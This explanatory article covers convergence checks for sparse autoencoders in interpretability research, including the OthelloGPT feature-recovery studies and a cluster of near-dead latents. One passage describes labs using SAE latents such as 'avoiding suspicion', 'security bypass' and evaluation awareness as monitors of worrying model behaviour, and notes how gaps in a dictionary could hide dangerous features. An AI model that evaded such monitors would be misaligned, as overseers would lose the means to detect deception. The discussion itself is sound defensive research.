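# Convergence checks for interpretability tools before their outputs are trusted

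## Sparse dictionaries and what it means for one to have converged

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which properties of an input a neural network represents internally and what it computes from them. One of the field's main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that researchers train to break another network's internal activity into parts simple enough to describe in words. Those parts depend partly on how the SAE's training went. A short run, a badly chosen setting or an unlucky random start can produce parts that reflect the SAE more than the network under study. A convergence check tests whether the training got far enough for people to rely on the result.

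### Neurons and superposition

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector, with one number for each neuron. The inputs that strongly activate a given neuron often have nothing in common, so the obvious way to interpret a network, looking for what those inputs share, often fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The model clearly handled Arabic script, but no neuron was specific to it. The neuron whose activity tracked Arabic best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

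The usual explanation is superposition. On this account, each feature (a property the network itself represents) corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the network represents more features than it has neurons. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this by training small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when they were absent 90% of the time.

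*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a still smaller case that shows why rarity matters. Suppose two features are each either present (1) or absent (0), and the network must store both in one number. It stores the first minus the second, so 1 means only the first is present, −1 means only the second is, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature independently appears in one input out of 20, both appear together in one out of 400, so the network can store twice as many features with few errors.

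Superposition is well established in toy networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it remains a hypothesis in large language models, partly because neurons with mixed responses can arise without it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions out of a large stock, it may be possible to learn the stock from many examples. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied SAEs to language models in this way within weeks of each other. An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes two things:

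c = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dc + a

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E is a direction to look for, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, c, has one entry for each latent (a unit of the SAE), and there are usually many more latents than neurons. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of D, weighted by c, plus a constant vector a, to produce a reconstruction x̂. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", which assumes that they match features of the network, though they may not.

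Training adjusts E, D, a and b to lower a loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. It pushes most activations to zero. Researchers mainly care about L0, the average number of latents active on one input, but L0 changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 penalty instead. Designers usually also hold each decoder column at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the columns to compensate, without becoming any sparser.

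The two founding papers differed in ways that later mattered. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights, forcing each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be the same, while Bricken and colleagues let them differ. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors and noted that larger dictionaries took longer to converge. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion after finding that more data made the latents subjectively sharper. They also periodically reset "dead" latents, which had stopped activating.

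Later designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity. TopK keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and zeroes the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues brought it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the largest activations across a batch, k per input on average, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes any activation below it. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic describes a version it uses.

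In a small example, x = (2, 1, 0.5), a = 0, and each of five latents has an encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. The dot product of x with each direction measures how far x points along it.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x | Activation, TopK with k = 2 | Activation, ReLU with offset −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
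| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |

With TopK, the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0.6, 0.8). It misses x by (0, 0.4, −0.3), a squared error of 0.25, or about 5% of the squared length of x. L0 is 2. Adding latent 3 at strength 0.5 would reduce the error to zero and raise L0 to 3.

The ReLU version picks the same two latents but at reduced strength. Its reconstruction is (1.5, 0.3, 0.4), and its squared error is 0.75, three times that of the TopK version. Yet with λ = 1 its loss is 0.75 + 2 = 2.75, against 0.25 + 3 = 3.25 for the TopK activations and 3.5 for the perfect three-latent reconstruction. The worst reconstruction of the three has the lowest loss, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct answer. This happens because the L1 penalty reduces the activations, an effect known as shrinkage,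 which is one reason TopK and JumpReLU have largely displaced the plain L1 design.

Two scores summarise how good a reconstruction is. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Loss recovered measures how well the studied network still predicts when x̂ replaces x inside it. A common version assigns 0 to the network's prediction loss with the activations zeroed out and 1 to its loss with them intact. One score can improve without the other, and reconstructions from early SAEs made the network's predictions noticeably worse. When Cunningham and colleagues substituted reconstructions in one layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain its predictions are) rose from 25 to 40.

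### What laboratories use the dictionaries for

Safety assessments now use these dictionaries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal notes from the company's interpretability team, describe the usual procedure. Researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, list the latents most active there, and investigate the important ones. Some appear to represent general tendencies, such as distress or evaluation awareness (the model representing that it is being tested). The team can then use those latents as probes to monitor other transcripts. It also used SAE latents in the system card, or published safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6.

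*White-Box Interpretability* is an outside summary of the internal analyses in Anthropic's 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through a snapshot of the model. The SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

If the latent labelled "avoiding suspicion" is really a blend of several features, its activity may raise a false alarm. An assessor could also be wrongly reassured by the lack of any warning if the dictionary has no latent for some dangerous feature. The second error seems worse, and reconstruction scores are poorly suited to catching it, since a rare feature contributes little to an average.

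### Comparing two dictionaries

Most convergence checks compare dictionaries from one run at two points in training, dictionaries from two runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), or a learned dictionary with a list of known features. The basic measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 7 in one run may correspond to latent 4,012 in another, and any comparison has to pair them up first.

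Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is a loose measure of how well two dictionaries match. For each latent in dictionary A, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any latent in dictionary B, then averages these maxima. Several latents in A can therefore match the same latent in B. One-to-one matching, computed with the Hungarian algorithm, pairs each latent in A with a different latent in B so that total similarity is as large as possible.

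Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) and one-to-one matching can give very different scores, even for dictionaries with only three latents. Let A contain (1, 0, 0), (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let B contain (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A's first two latents are near-duplicates, and both are closest to B's first latent. The maxima from A to B are therefore 1, 0.96 and 1, which gives an MMCS of 0.987. One-to-one matching can use B's first latent only once, so it pairs A's second latent with (0, 1, 0), at a similarity of 0.28, and the average falls to 0.76. The high MMCS makes the dictionaries look nearly identical, although A has nothing close to one of B's three latents.

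MMCS also depends on direction. In the same example, computing it from B to A gives 0.76. The forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* makes this point for dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, where the two directions average over different numbers of maxima. An MMCS score also means little without the score of random dictionaries of the same size for comparison, because the best of many chance matches is always above zero.

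One-to-one matching always returns a pairing, however bad. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and notes that the two matchings can largely agree on which features pair up while far fewer of the pairs are closely aligned. Convergence checks therefore need to report the similarities too, preferably as the share of pairs above a strict threshold.

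### Five meanings of "converged"

When a paper says that an SAE has converged, it may mean any of the following:

- The loss has levelled off, and more training steps hardly lower it.
- Benchmark scores have levelled off. These include explained variance, loss recovered and automated ratings of how well a verbal description predicts a latent's activity.
- The directions have stopped moving, so that a much longer run would end with nearly the same dictionary.
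- Independent runs agree, latent by latent, when only the seed differs.
- The dictionary has recovered the true features: each feature of the network has its own latent pointing the same way.

People who interpret latents need the last of these, or something close to it. The others are easier to measure, and failing one of them is informative. If two runs produce clearly different directions for the same supposed features, at least one run is wrong about them, and if the directions are still moving, the current ones are not final. Passing these checks is much weaker evidence, for reasons that differ from check to check.

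The loss can flatten while some features have barely begun to train. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an example in a toy network rather than an SAE. The network had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension and superposition was unnecessary. Yet after a fixed number of training steps, about 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition when each was absent from 99% of inputs, compared with about 8% when each was absent from 95%. Rare features appear in few batches and so receive few updates, and training for a number of steps tuned on common features left the rare ones half-trained. The same should hold for an SAE's rare latents, which will barely affect the average loss.

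An SAE's benchmark scores can level off at a high value even when its latents reveal little about what the network learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on models whose weights were still random. The two groups had broadly similar interpretability ratings and standard quality scores. Bricken and colleagues had already looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, and reported finding none that satisfied them.

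Directions can stop moving because the training schedule stops them. In the recipe Anthropic published in January 2025, the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training, so the directions stop moving at the end of any run. The sparsity penalty rises throughout the run, so the losses at steps 10,000 and 100,000 measure different things. A fair test of stability is to train a second SAE for much longer, with the schedule stretched to match, and compare the two final dictionaries. A match shows only that training has settled.

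Agreement between runs is the most persuasive of the four, and Bricken and colleagues used a demanding version of it. They trained two language models from different seeds, trained an SAE on each, and matched each latent to the one in the other SAE with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for the models' own neurons. This is good evidence that the latents are more than noise. But Bricken and colleagues noted that if the latents are artefacts of the method, agreement shows only that the method produces them consistently.

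Separate training runs can be expected to produce some of the same artefacts, because the L1 penalty can favour an incorrect dictionary. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when present, and "dog" never occurs without "animal". A correct dictionary needs both latents on every dog input, for an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with one latent for "animal" and one for the combined direction needs only the second latent on those inputs, for a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so an ideal optimiser would choose the incorrect one for its lower penalty from every starting point, and the runs would agree completely. This failure is called absorption. The problem is worse if the two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that no training objective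 based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

The most direct evidence that these checks fall short comes from synthetic data, where the true features are known. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) fixed 256 feature directions in 64 dimensions and generated activations from random sparse combinations of them. Plascencia then trained 200 plain L1 SAEs, with 20 random starts at each of ten settings. An SAE counted as recovering the features only if every true feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

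No run achieved it. Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout, but features matched their latents in only 215 of 51,200 cases (0.42%). At the setting with the best typical alignment, the median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.727, and doubling the training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised it only to 0.729. Runs from different random starts ended with nearly identical losses and the same poor alignment, though Plascencia does not report whether their individual latents agreed. A further 3,300 fits with a more conventional optimiser recovered nothing, although a third of those had only 128 latents and could not have succeeded.

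This result proves that the gap is possible but does not show how common it is. Plascencia used an older design that did not revive dead latents and drew the feature directions only once, and other toy studies report latents that line up with known features under easier conditions. An experienced researcher would also have found it odd that roughly 75 to 125 latents were active on each input when the data contained only four to eight active features. On a real network, though, nobody knows how many features should be active, so the same symptom would be harder to recognise.

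Every check on a real language model is limited because no one knows its true features. We can measure recovery only where the features are known beforehand, as with synthetic data or a network trained on a task whose relevant properties people can list. Elsewhere, recovery may not even be well defined. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the L1 penalty, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no kink to mark a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition. If they are right, stable directions and agreement between runs are about the most we can expect from a language model's dictionary, and papers that interpret one ought to report both.

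## The Othello model: 9 of 180 known features, then 33

Networks trained on board games avoid part of this problem, because researchers can list in advance some of the features the network ought to represent. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a small language model whose "words" are moves, to predict the next legal move. The model is never given the board, but anyone can reconstruct it from the moves and check whether the model's activations contain the same information.

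In 2024 Robert Huben, who co-wrote the SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues, used this setting to count how many of 180 known features an SAE would find. Huben first reported 9 and soon revised the count to 33.

### Where the 180 features come from

Huben trained a new copy of OthelloGPT, with eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers, and then trained linear probes on its activations at layer 6. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in activation space indicates a given property. These probes classified each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move, or holding an opponent's disc. Earlier probes for black and white discs had error rates of 20% or more because the network represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than by colour. With three possible states for each of the 64 squares, there are 192 directions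 to find.

Huben scored each direction by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose a direction is meant to detect that a certain square is empty. Its AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random board where the square is empty than to a random board where it is occupied, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1 and a useless one gets 0.5. If the scores are 5 and 2 on two boards where the square is empty, and 3, 1 and 0 on three where it is occupied, the board with the empty square scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

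Huben counted any score above 0.9 as accurate but admitted that the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. All the probe directions passed except the 12 for the four central squares, which hold discs from the start of the game. The remaining 180 correspond to features that the network demonstrably encodes and that an SAE might be expected to find.

### Nine easy ones

The SAE followed Cunningham and colleagues' design, with tied weights and an L1 penalty. Its input also came from layer 6, and it had 1,024 latents, twice the number of input dimensions. Huben trained it for four epochs (passes through the data) on 100,000 games, using the middle 52 positions of each game.

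Nine latents classified the state of a square with an AUROC above 0.9, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. The best latent for telling whose disc was on a square reached 0.86, on a corner, and the best for any other square reached 0.83. Empty squares and corners are the easy cases, because the list of moves shows directly whether anyone has played on a square, and a disc in a corner can never be flipped. The SAE had found almost nothing that depended on tracking flips, which is the hard part of following an Othello game.

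Few of the usual health metrics showed any sign of this. Only 0.2% of the latents were dead (about two of 1,024), so the SAE would easily have passed a check for dead latents. About 122 latents were active on each input, which Huben thought acceptable because a perfect dictionary would need 64 to give the state of every square, plus some for whatever else the network represents. The SAE left 17% of the variance unexplained, which is more worrying, but there was no agreed pass mark for it. Huben did not measure loss recovered.

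Huben also trained the SAE ten times with different seeds, changing the starting weights and the order of the data. The runs repeatedly found classifiers for the corners and the ring of squares around the centre. The SAE therefore passed the seed check too, but Huben compared only which squares had a classifier. Matching the dictionaries latent by latent would have been stricter and might have shown less agreement. Ten runs with the same design and amount of training can also all find the same easy features and miss the rest. Seed comparisons in language models have the same weakness, and there is no list of known features to show what the runs missed.

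In a later study, *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on their own OthelloGPT from ten seeds, took the 50 best latents from each with an AUROC above 0.7, and counted which squares those latents classified. They describe the results as robust because the maps combine ten seeds, but adding up counts does not show that any particular latent reappeared across seeds. They found latents tracking whether a disc was safe from being flipped mainly in layers 2 to 4, and the results varied between the two seeds they compared.

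### From 9 to 33

Commenters on Huben's report suggested training on earlier layers and untying the weights. Untying matters because the best direction for detecting a feature is not always the best one for writing it back. Huben tried both changes within days.

Most of the gain came from changing the layer. An SAE on layer 3 found up to 30 accurate classifiers, apparently still with tied weights. Untying the weights then gave what Huben called a small improvement, mostly in layers 2 to 4, and the headline count rose to 33. If the 30 did come from a tied SAE, the change of layer accounts for about 21 of the 24 extra features and untying for about three. Almost all the layer 3 classifiers were for squares next to the centre or on the edge of the board. Only one was for a square in the ring between, and untying did not fill that gap.

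Layer 3's much better result is surprising, because linear probes get more accurate with depth. One commenter, who had studied how the network uses its board representation, suggested that it uses the board mostly in its middle layers. The later layers have to determine which moves are legal, and the state of each square matters only for working that out. A probe can pick up a weak signal because it is trained to find that signal, whereas an SAE gains little from using a latent on something that contributes little to the activations. If so, the original count of 9 reflects the choice of layer as much as the limits of SAEs, and none of the health figures would have revealed that either.

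### A sign of undertraining

The SAE was still missing 147 features, and another commenter suspected that it hadn't trained for long enough. The commenter based this on a plot Huben had posted of SAEs trained with different L1 penalties.

Sparsity trades off against accuracy, so plotting L0 against unexplained variance for such a series shows a frontier, the lowest error reached at each level of sparsity. In the commenter's experience, the frontier should be a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of L0 cuts the error by the same proportion. For example, errors of 20%, 14% and 9.8% at L0 values of 50, 100 and 200 would lie on a straight line, because each error is 0.7 times the one before. If the middle SAE had an error of 17% instead, it would lie above the line, and one likely reason is that its training stopped too early. SAEs with different penalties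 can need different amounts of training, so a series of short runs may bend or scatter even if longer runs would not.

In Huben's plot, the SAEs in the series had trained for one epoch each, while the final SAE had trained for four and landed well beyond the frontier that the others formed. If one epoch had been enough, three more would have changed the result little. The commenter concluded that the SAEs might be substantially undertrained and that 10 or even 100 times more data "wouldn't be crazy".

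This seems a good diagnostic because it needs no known features, and researchers usually train several SAEs to choose a penalty anyway. However, the gain between one and four epochs proves that one was too few, but is only suggestive about whether four were enough. The straight line is also a rule of thumb. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports clean scaling laws for SAEs on language models, so it is reasonable to expect regular behaviour, but an Othello network could differ. Finally, the plot measures only sparsity and error, so an SAE could be on the frontier and still have the wrong latents.

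The training was short by later standards but normal for its time. It used four passes through 100,000 games, or about 21 million activation vectors, of which only 5.2 million were distinct. This was within the range that Cunningham and colleagues had used. Huben suggested using more data and switching to Li and colleagues' original network as next steps.

### Was the network or the target at fault?

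The original network mattered because Huben's copy was much weaker. Huben trained the copy on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original, and it predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01%. Probes on the copy misjudged 10% of squares, while other researchers had reduced that error to 0.5% on a well-trained network. A less precise representation of the board might well be harder for an SAE to pick out. Huben replied that probes could still find the features, so an SAE's failure to find them was worth knowing about.

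A second team had already trained SAEs on layer 6 of the original OthelloGPT, which was the better network. They tried several sizes and L1 penalties, and reported "extremely similar results" in the comments. This makes it unlikely that the weak network or an unlucky choice of penalty explains most of the shortfall. It is much weaker evidence against undertraining, because the team gave no figures and did not mention how long they had trained.

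The more serious objection was that single squares may have been the wrong features to expect from the SAE. Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the SAE Lens software library, pointed out that the L1 penalty encourages latents for combinations of squares, for the same reason that it produces absorption. The reduction in penalty grows with the size of the combination. If five squares in a row have directions at right angles and equal strength, separate latents incur a total penalty of 5 units, while a single latent for the whole row incurs about 2.2. Random Othello games may contain enough runs of same-coloured discs to make such latents worthwhile. Huben had found one that activated when the squares F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly when E2 to E6 were.

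On this view, more training would not help much and could even make the SAE better at finding combinations. If Bloom is right that the missing information sits in latents for combinations, several latents together should give the state of a square even though no single latent does, a prediction others could test.

### What later dictionaries recovered

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) turned this into a benchmark in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two networks, the original OthelloGPT and a similar one trained on chess games, and gave each SAE two scores based on F1. F1 combines precision (how often the property is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the property is present). It is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is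 low.

- Coverage takes each property, such as "my disc is on d3", finds the single latent with the highest F1 for it, and averages these best scores over all properties.
- Board reconstruction first labels each latent with every property that it indicates with at least 95% precision. It then rebuilds the board on new games from the labels of whichever latents are active, and computes the F1 of the result.

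Suppose five latents each activate on a different fifth of the boards where my disc is on d3, and on no other boards. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33 and it would fail Huben's test badly. Its AUROC is 0.6 because most comparisons are ties at zero. But one of the five is active whenever my disc is on d3, so together they show perfectly whether it is there, and reconstruction scores 1.

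The table gives the best scores Karvonen and colleagues obtained. The first row is a baseline from SAEs trained on networks whose weights were still random.

| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

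This is roughly what Bloom predicted. The best SAEs contained nearly all the information about the Othello board, but mostly not as one latent per square. Karvonen's account of the work, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, contrasts this approach with Huben's 33 single-square classifiers. It compares the network to chess experts, who remember realistic positions much better than random ones, apparently because they store patterns of pieces. It also says that nobody knows the highest achievable coverage, since an SAE that faithfully reflected the network might score well below 1.

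The published Othello coverage figure of 0.52 is probably too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the benchmark doesn't score empty squares but still counts them in the average, dividing by 192 properties when only 128 can score anything. An SAE's coverage therefore cannot exceed 0.667. If the 0.52 was calculated this way, as Cao and colleagues imply, the average over the 128 scored properties is about 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above the limit, so it must have been calculated differently. Even at 0.78, individual latents did clearly worse than probes.

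It is hard to say how much of the improvement over Huben came from longer training. Karvonen and colleagues used 300 million tokens, about 14 times as many as Huben, but they also used the stronger network, untied weights and four or eight times as many latents, and they changed the test. None of the Othello studies discussed here varied training length alone. The evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate, but undertraining probably explains some of the missing features, and the single-square test probably explains many of the rest.

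Karvonen and colleagues also found that standard scores could miss real differences between SAEs. SAEs with 8,192 latents did about as well as those with 4,096 on L0 and loss recovered, but better on both board measures. Counting dead latents does catch some failures, such as a chess SAE on layer 3 that had fewer than 100 live latents and recovered very little of the board.

A dictionary can still find useful features when many of its latents are dead. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained untied SAEs with 1,024 latents on the separate components of a smaller Othello network. About 75% of the latents were dead and reconstruction was nearly perfect, which they attributed to an L1 penalty that was probably too small. They still found every type of feature that probes had found, including latents for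 the current move, the owner of a square, empty squares and legal moves. Latents for the board state appeared mainly in the middle layers and latents for legal moves in the last, which fits the explanation for Huben's better results on layer 3.

But finding every type is a much weaker result than finding every feature, and He and colleagues gave no count to compare with Huben's 33. Anthropic's interpretability team also noted that an average of 60 to 100 latents were active for each activation vector, which had only 128 numbers. In the team's experience, latents in such dense dictionaries tend to respond to several unrelated things when weakly active.

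More recently, Zhang (2026) examined how many latents people can explain, rather than how many known features have a latent, in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*. The study used JumpReLU SAEs on a network that plays on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang fitted simple decision rules about the game to each latent. The rules described 35.8% of latents almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) in the first layer, but only 6.8% in the last.

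Zhang argues that insufficient training cannot be the cause, because the network predicted legal moves almost as well with the SAE's reconstruction in place. This doesn't follow, because an SAE can reconstruct well and still have poor latents, as in Plascencia's synthetic tests. Zhang also gives a more convincing explanation, which is that the list of hand-written game properties contained no adequate description for 13–20% of the units examined.

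In the newest comparison, from November 2026, Cao and colleagues took eight SAE designs, each with 8,192 latents, and chose versions with similar sparsity, at an L0 of about 219. Karvonen and colleagues had released five of these SAEs, and the other three were new. All eight took their input from the original OthelloGPT after its sixth layer. Board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, while a linear probe at the same point classified 99.4% of squares correctly. In a wider sweep of settings, coverage still peaked near 0.5, about the same as in 2024. SAEs of the same size and similar sparsity can thus differ by a factor of two in how much of the board they recover, but that score can't be calculated for a network without a known board.

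## A cluster of near-dead latents mistaken for a property of the model

Most networks have no known ground truth, such as a game's board state, to check a dictionary against, so researchers often rely on agreement between seeds instead. In 2023, a direction that reappeared almost exactly in a second training run was probably a side effect of how training shuts down useless latents, though it looked like a discovery about the language model.

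### Nearly 10,000 latents with one encoder direction

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) repeated the main experiment of Bricken and colleagues on a different one-layer language model. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion activation vectors from the model's 2,048 neurons. The core result held up. The SAE recovered 92% of the loss, and six of the first eight ordinary latents that Nanda examined seemed interpretable.

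Nanda found no truly dead latents, but about 60% were active on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). These latents formed a group clearly separate from the rest and contributed very little, since loss recovered was still 91% without them.

The latents in the cluster had nearly identical encoder directions, but their decoder directions were scattered. Of the encoder directions, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their mean, whereas two random directions in 2,048 dimensions usually have a similarity between about -0.05 and 0.05. One input activated 95% of the cluster at once.

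Nanda then trained a second SAE from a different seed and found the same thing. The cosine similarity between the two mean directions was 0.96. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was "a true thing about the model and not just an autoencoder artifact", but could not work out what it represented. The inputs that activated it most had no obvious theme, and the activation fell after edits that hardly changed their meaning. The direction did not match the average activation or the main directions in which activations varied.

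Nanda also tried to remove the cluster by training another SAE with its weights held at right angles to the shared direction. The new SAE developed its own cluster of rare latents, which shared a different direction.

Bricken and colleagues had seen a smaller cluster of this kind, which held 7% of the latents in their main SAE; another 4% were dead. They already thought the cluster was an artefact of training, though they did not know its cause. Nanda's cluster may have been so much bigger because Nanda's SAE had four times as many latents, or because of how Nanda reset the rare ones. Nanda gave them new random weights, while Bricken and colleagues pointed each reset latent at an input that their SAE reconstructed badly, which they had found worked better.

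### The rival account: latents that were still dying

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these latents were dying but not yet dead. A latent that doesn't help reconstruction still adds to the L1 penalty whenever it is active, so training pushes its activation down. But its weights change only on inputs that activate it, so it changes more slowly as it activates less often, and going from very rare to dead could take a huge number of steps. Bricken and colleagues had reported that longer training killed more of the cluster. They warned that some latents are dead for practical purposes but don't show up in a count of dead latents.

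This account also explains the shared direction. For a latent with a given offset, some encoder direction w makes the average activation as small as possible. This direction defines a plane with almost all the data on one side. The best w depends on the data and not on where the latent started, so dying latents should all move towards it in every run. It would have no meaning a person could find, because training selects it for the inputs it excludes. If that direction is blocked, another may do nearly as well, which would explain the second cluster. No comparable effect pulls the decoder directions together.

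The commenter supported this with the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions. A value of 1 means that the encoder reads back at full strength whatever the decoder writes, as expected if a latent detects something and reconstructs it. Bricken and colleagues' ordinary latents had values close to 1, but those in their rare cluster had values spread roughly evenly around zero. Nanda's SAE showed much the same pattern. Nanda found the argument persuasive, and guessed in another comment that the cluster was an artefact of training that had picked up some odd property of the network.

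If the latents were dying, they should have become steadily rarer without levelling off. To test this, the commenter proposed leaving a random subset of them alone and watching. Nanda's post already contained some evidence that they were not dying. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare latents started to activate more often, and by 2 billion most of them were active on between one in 30,000 and one in 10,000 tokens.

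This was not a clean test, though, because until then Nanda had been resetting every latent with a firing frequency below one in 100,000 at intervals of 120 million tokens, which gave the rarest latents little time to die. A bug had also allowed the lengths of the decoder columns to change, which Nanda warned might have affected other results.

### Anthropic's explanation

In February 2024 Anthropic published a short note that explained where the common direction came from. The steps are as follows:

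1. Some latents never acquire a useful decoder direction. Whenever one of them is active, the gradient therefore reduces its activation.
2. This drives its encoder weights on most of the network's neurons towards zero.
3. A small number of neurons are weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE design of Bricken and colleagues subtracts a learned constant vector, the pre-encoder bias, from every input before encoding it. Each weakly active neuron therefore reaches the encoder as nearly the same nonzero number every time.
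4. A weight of the opposite sign on such a neuron lowers the latent's activation by a fixed amount on every input, just as a more negative offset would. Training therefore strengthens these weights at the same time as it lowers the offset itself.

Suppose an encoder takes input from three neurons, and the third input is always −0.5. Two latents start with perpendicular encoder directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). As they die, their original weights shrink to 0.1 and their weights on the third neuron grow to 1, giving (0.1, 0, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1). Their cosine similarity is now 0.99, and the third input subtracts 0.5 from each latent's activation every time. Their decoder directions can still be anything.

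The best evidence for this comes from the encoder weights. Anthropic found that latents in the cluster had almost all their weight on the weakly active neurons. Ordinary latents had similar weights on those neurons but also had large weights elsewhere. So the common direction was present in almost every latent, and those in the cluster had little else. Anthropic presented the rest of the account, about gradients and useless decoder directions, as a hypothesis.

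The account also explains something that had puzzled the commenter. Dying latents ought to have very negative offsets, and they did in Bricken and colleagues' SAE but not in Nanda's. If the encoder weights can suppress the latents instead, the offsets don't need to be very negative. The account fits less well with Nanda's observation that the shared direction was not sparse across neurons, although a "small number" of 2,048 neurons could still be a hundred or more.

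Anthropic's next training recipe, from *Circuits Updates – April 2024*, had no pre-encoder bias. Large SAEs trained the old way had often ended up with many dead or nearly identical latents, while under the new recipe fewer than 1% were dead. The explanation would predict this improvement, but the recipe also changed the sparsity penalty, the starting weights and the training schedule, so we can't tell from this result whether the bias caused the problem.

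### What a second seed leaves unchanged

Nanda's two runs used different seeds but the same network, SAE design, penalty and optimiser, so anything these determine will appear in both. Agreement between the runs could not rule out an artefact that the method always produces. The direction did contain some information about the network, since it depended on which neurons were weakly active. Nanda's guess in the comments was closer to the truth than the original reading.

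The strongest evidence against a real feature was the scatter in the latents' decoder directions, and Nanda had this evidence from the start. If thousands of latents had all detected the same feature, their decoder directions should have been roughly the same, but Anthropic described them as indistinguishable from random. An SAE with tied weights would have hidden this, so researchers comparing seeds should match decoders as well as encoders. It would also help to change part of the training procedure, such as the pre-encoder bias, and see whether the shared encoder direction still appears.

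The firing rates are weaker evidence. Bricken and colleagues' longer runs support the idea that the latents were dying, but the late rise in Nanda's run counts against a simple version of that idea.

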